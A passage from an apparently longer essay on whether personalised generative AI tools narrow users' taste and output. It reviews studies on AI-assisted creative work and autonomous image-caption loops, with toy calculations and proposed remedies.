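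Exposure can also put people off. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin and colleagues showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, who specialised in glowing cottages, and the students liked them less the more they saw them. People might tire of a tool's glossy default style in the same way. Whether exposure increases or decreases liking probably depends on the picture, and none of these experiments tested months of use of a tool that responds to the viewer.

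A toy calculation shows how much a small effect could matter if it does run toward the default. Suppose Ruth's taste starts 0.4 from the default on some scale. Each picture lies halfway between her current taste and the default, and her taste moves 5% of the way toward each picture. The gap then shrinks by 2.5% per round:

gap after n rounds = 0.4 × 0.975^n

It is 0.31 after ten rounds, half its original size after about 27, and 0.11 after 50. The 5% is an invented figure. But no single step would be large enough for Ruth to notice, and a tool that kept updating her profile would still predict her choices well throughout, because the profile would change along with her taste.

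Better personalisation slows the drift. If each picture lies only a tenth of the way to the default, the gap after 50 rounds is still 0.31.

The effort of explaining one's taste can speed up this drift. Suppose the person in the table whose taste is 1 from the default has her taste move by the same 5%. At first her average output lies halfway, as in the toy loop. After five rounds her taste has come within 0.87 of the default, and explaining it is no longer worth the effort. From then on she accepts the default, and each picture moves her taste twice as far for a given distance from the default. After 50 rounds about 9% of her original distance remains, compared with 28% if she had kept explaining.

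### Homogenisation in people's work

Most experiments on people's work have lasted a single session, so they measure how a tool changes what people make, not what they like. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone. A second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

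Writers who could get five ideas from AI produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication). But the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's cosine similarity to the average of the others in its group and multiplied it by 100. People who wrote alone averaged about 90.0. Access to one idea added 0.87 and access to five added 0.72. Those increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone.

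The likely cause is anchoring, since the stories also moved closer to the model's ideas. Each writer had a reason to accept help, because readers enjoyed the result more. The loss of variety appeared only across the group, which is why Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Ruth could be delighted with every picture she makes and still contribute to that loss.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the loss of diversity is inevitable. It repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas. Similarity was 0.49 points lower with one idea and 0.36 lower with five, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't support the paper's heading that diversity "increased".

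With only 97 stories, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but its margins of error narrowly exclude increases as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. It can't establish that the personas made the difference, because it compared assisted writers only with people who wrote alone, not with a group that received ordinary ideas. The new result might come from different participants or a different model.

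### Does personalisation keep work varied?

Personalised help might keep people's work varied, even if generic help makes it more alike. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) claim to have found this in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*. They asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. Some worked with a generic assistant built on GPT-4o. Others used the same assistant with a profile of themselves, drawn from personality and creativity tests and an interview about how they work. A third group unknowingly got an assistant with another participant's profile.

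Campaigns written with the personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale. A language model judged the quality, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of 200 human experts. To measure variety, Kelley and colleagues extracted each campaign's main themes and calculated how far they were from the average campaign, a score they call creativity.

| How the campaign was made | Average variety score | 95% interval |
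|---|---|---|
| Personalised assistant | 52.3 | 46.8 to 57.8 |
| Generic assistant | 53.7 | 48.2 to 59.2 |
| Assistant with another participant's profile | 56.5 | 51.0 to 62.1 |
| Model alone | 31.8 | 26.8 to 36.7 |

The personalised campaigns were slightly less varied than the generic ones, but the difference of 1.4 points has a margin of error of almost 8, so personalisation may slightly raise or lower variety. The experiment's only clear difference was between people working with an assistant and the model working alone.

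Kelley and colleagues base their claim on the highest-quality third of campaigns, where personalised campaigns scored 20.5 points higher for variety than generic ones. But personalisation also affected which campaigns reached that group, so the people compared there no longer come from a fair random split. Since the overall averages hardly differ, personalised campaigns must have scored lower than generic ones outside the top third, by about 12 points if the quality groups were equal in size.

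The gain also doesn't seem to depend on whose profile it was. Within the same top third, another participant's profile raised variety by 15.5 points, and the 5-point gap is well within the margin of error. Having any specific person to write for may have been enough to move the assistant off its usual themes. The profiles described personality and working style, not taste, so we can infer little from the experiment about a tool that has learned Ruth's liking for grain.

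### Loops without a person

Homogenisation is most extreme when models work only from each other's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had the image generator SDXL make a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and SDXL made the next picture from that description. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, at seven settings for randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

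One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across the 700 runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". More randomness made the steps larger, but the runs still ended on much the same scenes.

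The clustering method would sort even varied pictures into groups, so the number 12 is weak evidence of narrowing by itself. The recurring lighthouses and cathedrals are better evidence. Similar clusters appeared when the researchers combined four generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. Much of the loss may therefore happen when the describing model reduces a picture to 50 words.

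*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran a similar loop and found that, from the second round on, each image was usually very similar to the one before. This shows that the loops settled quickly, but not that different loops settle on the same picture.

These results are relevant to tools that work unattended. A tool creates the same kind of loop if it describes Ruth's saved pictures in words, generates new ones from the description, and adds those to her profile without asking her. The results don't predict what happens when Ruth picks a picture at every step, since she can reject the lighthouse.

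### How a profile locks a user in

A profile can also trap someone whose taste is far from the default. Suppose Ruth likes grainy photographs and gouache illustrations equally, and the tool has recorded one like for each. It picks the style of each new picture at random, in proportion to her recorded likes, and she likes everything it makes. By the time she has given 100 likes, there is about an even chance that one style has at least 75 of them. The tool would then infer a strong preference she doesn't have, based on an imbalance its own choices created. A tool that always picked the leading style would show her only that style after one more like.

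Feedback of this kind can also make people more alike. Castro and colleagues cite a simulation by Chaney and colleagues (2018), in which a recommendation system that learned from responses to its own recommendations could make users' behaviour more similar. Hintze and colleagues write that researchers have documented recommenders shifting people's preferences toward the mainstream, but one of the two works they cite is a simulation framework.

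Lock-in can happen without any feedback if Ruth's taste changes. If the tool counts all her judgements equally and she has made 200, she will have to make another 200 before the profile is halfway to her new taste.

People's taste develops through meeting things they didn't already like. Hume's reader could move from Ovid to Horace only because someone had shown him Horace. If a profile governs everything Ruth sees, she may never have that experience. This loss is behind Arielli's worry about an aesthetic echo chamber, and it counts against the defence that the profile gives Ruth what she asked for and that a tool has no business improving her.

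By the same reasoning, movement toward the default isn't always a failure. If she comes to enjoy bright pictures after seeing many kinds, her taste has developed, but if she has seen little else for a year, her preference may just be a result of what the tool showed her.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it mainly counters | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate variety | Lock-in | Some pictures she won't want | One small experiment on stories |
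| A profile she can edit or switch off | Both | Her time and attention | Argument only |
| Old judgements that lose weight | Lock-in | A noisier profile that forgets rare jobs | Arithmetic only |
| Periodic work without the tool | The slide to the default | Time and skill | Proof and simulation, not tried on people |

Deliberate variety means reserving some pictures for styles that the profile wouldn't choose. In the example with photographs and gouache, the tool could pick the style of one picture in six by tossing a coin. This would eventually restore the balance, but slowly, with only about a third of the imbalance disappearing between 100 likes and 1,000. An easier correction is to record how often the tool showed each style and count likes per showing. If Ruth liked 30 of 30 photographs and 3 of 3 gouaches, both rates are 100%. The coin toss is still necessary, because a style that never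 appears has no rate.

The tool could also use a stranger's profile for an occasional picture. In the campaign experiment, the group with other people's profiles had the highest average variety, although the difference could be chance. Of these experiments, only the persona study varied the ideas on purpose, so we can't assume that any of this works over months of use.

Letting Ruth edit her profile deals with both failures, provided she notices them. In a poster, Guo and colleagues call for letting users control the strength of their preferences, so Ruth could turn her profile down without deleting it. But people are poor judges of whether a tool is personalised. In Kelley and colleagues' experiment, 72% of those with the generic assistant said it seemed tailored to them. A switch for the profile is more useful if it shows the results of the same prompt with and without the profile, side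 by side.

Giving older judgements less weight helps the tool keep up with changes in Ruth's taste. If each judgement keeps 98% of its weight whenever she makes a new one, the profile gets halfway to a new taste after about 34 judgements. But however many judgements she makes, the profile is never more precise than one based on about 99 equally weighted judgements. If her taste hasn't changed, the lost precision brings no benefit. Fading may also erase what the tool has learned about her taste in birthday cards, which she makes only twice a year, so the tool should fade judgements separately for each kind of job. Fading doesn't prevent the slide to the default, and may speed it up by discarding the record of what she liked before.

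Working without the tool is the safeguard with the strongest theoretical support. Castro and colleagues prove that if people can do the work themselves with some fixed amount of effort, the variety of outputs never falls below a certain level, even with repeated retraining. In their simulations, variety falls and rises in cycles. As the tool narrows, people with unusual taste stop using it, and what they make by hand enters the next round of training data. The tool improves, they come back, and it begins to narrow again. This cycle depends on people keeping the skill to work alone, which long use of a generator might erode.

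For Ruth, time away could mean taking photographs or looking through old favourites. In the toy loop, suppose that after each generated picture she looks at one that matches her original taste, and it pulls her by the same 5%. The gap then stops shrinking at about 0.27.

Developers can counter narrowing in a way users can't, because they choose the training data. Castro and colleagues simulated adding human work to each round of retraining, in a population whose tastes had a variance of 1. The variance of outputs held at 0.57 when the added work came from the most unusual 1% of people, but at only 0.05 when it came from the most typical 50%, whose work mostly duplicated what the tool already made. Filters that discard contested or unconventional images therefore remove the data that would do the most to preserve variety.

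Ruth can check for drift with pictures that the tool did not make. She could pick the photograph she prefers from each of 50 pairs, one polished and one rough, and repeat the exercise every few months. If she normally repeats 80% of her choices, about ten answers will change by chance, in either direction. If nine of the ten change toward the polished photograph, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a result only about once in 100 times. The tool should also keep a dated copy of her first profile. She can then compare new pictures made with the old and current profiles, without knowing which is which, and keep the profile whose pictures she prefers.
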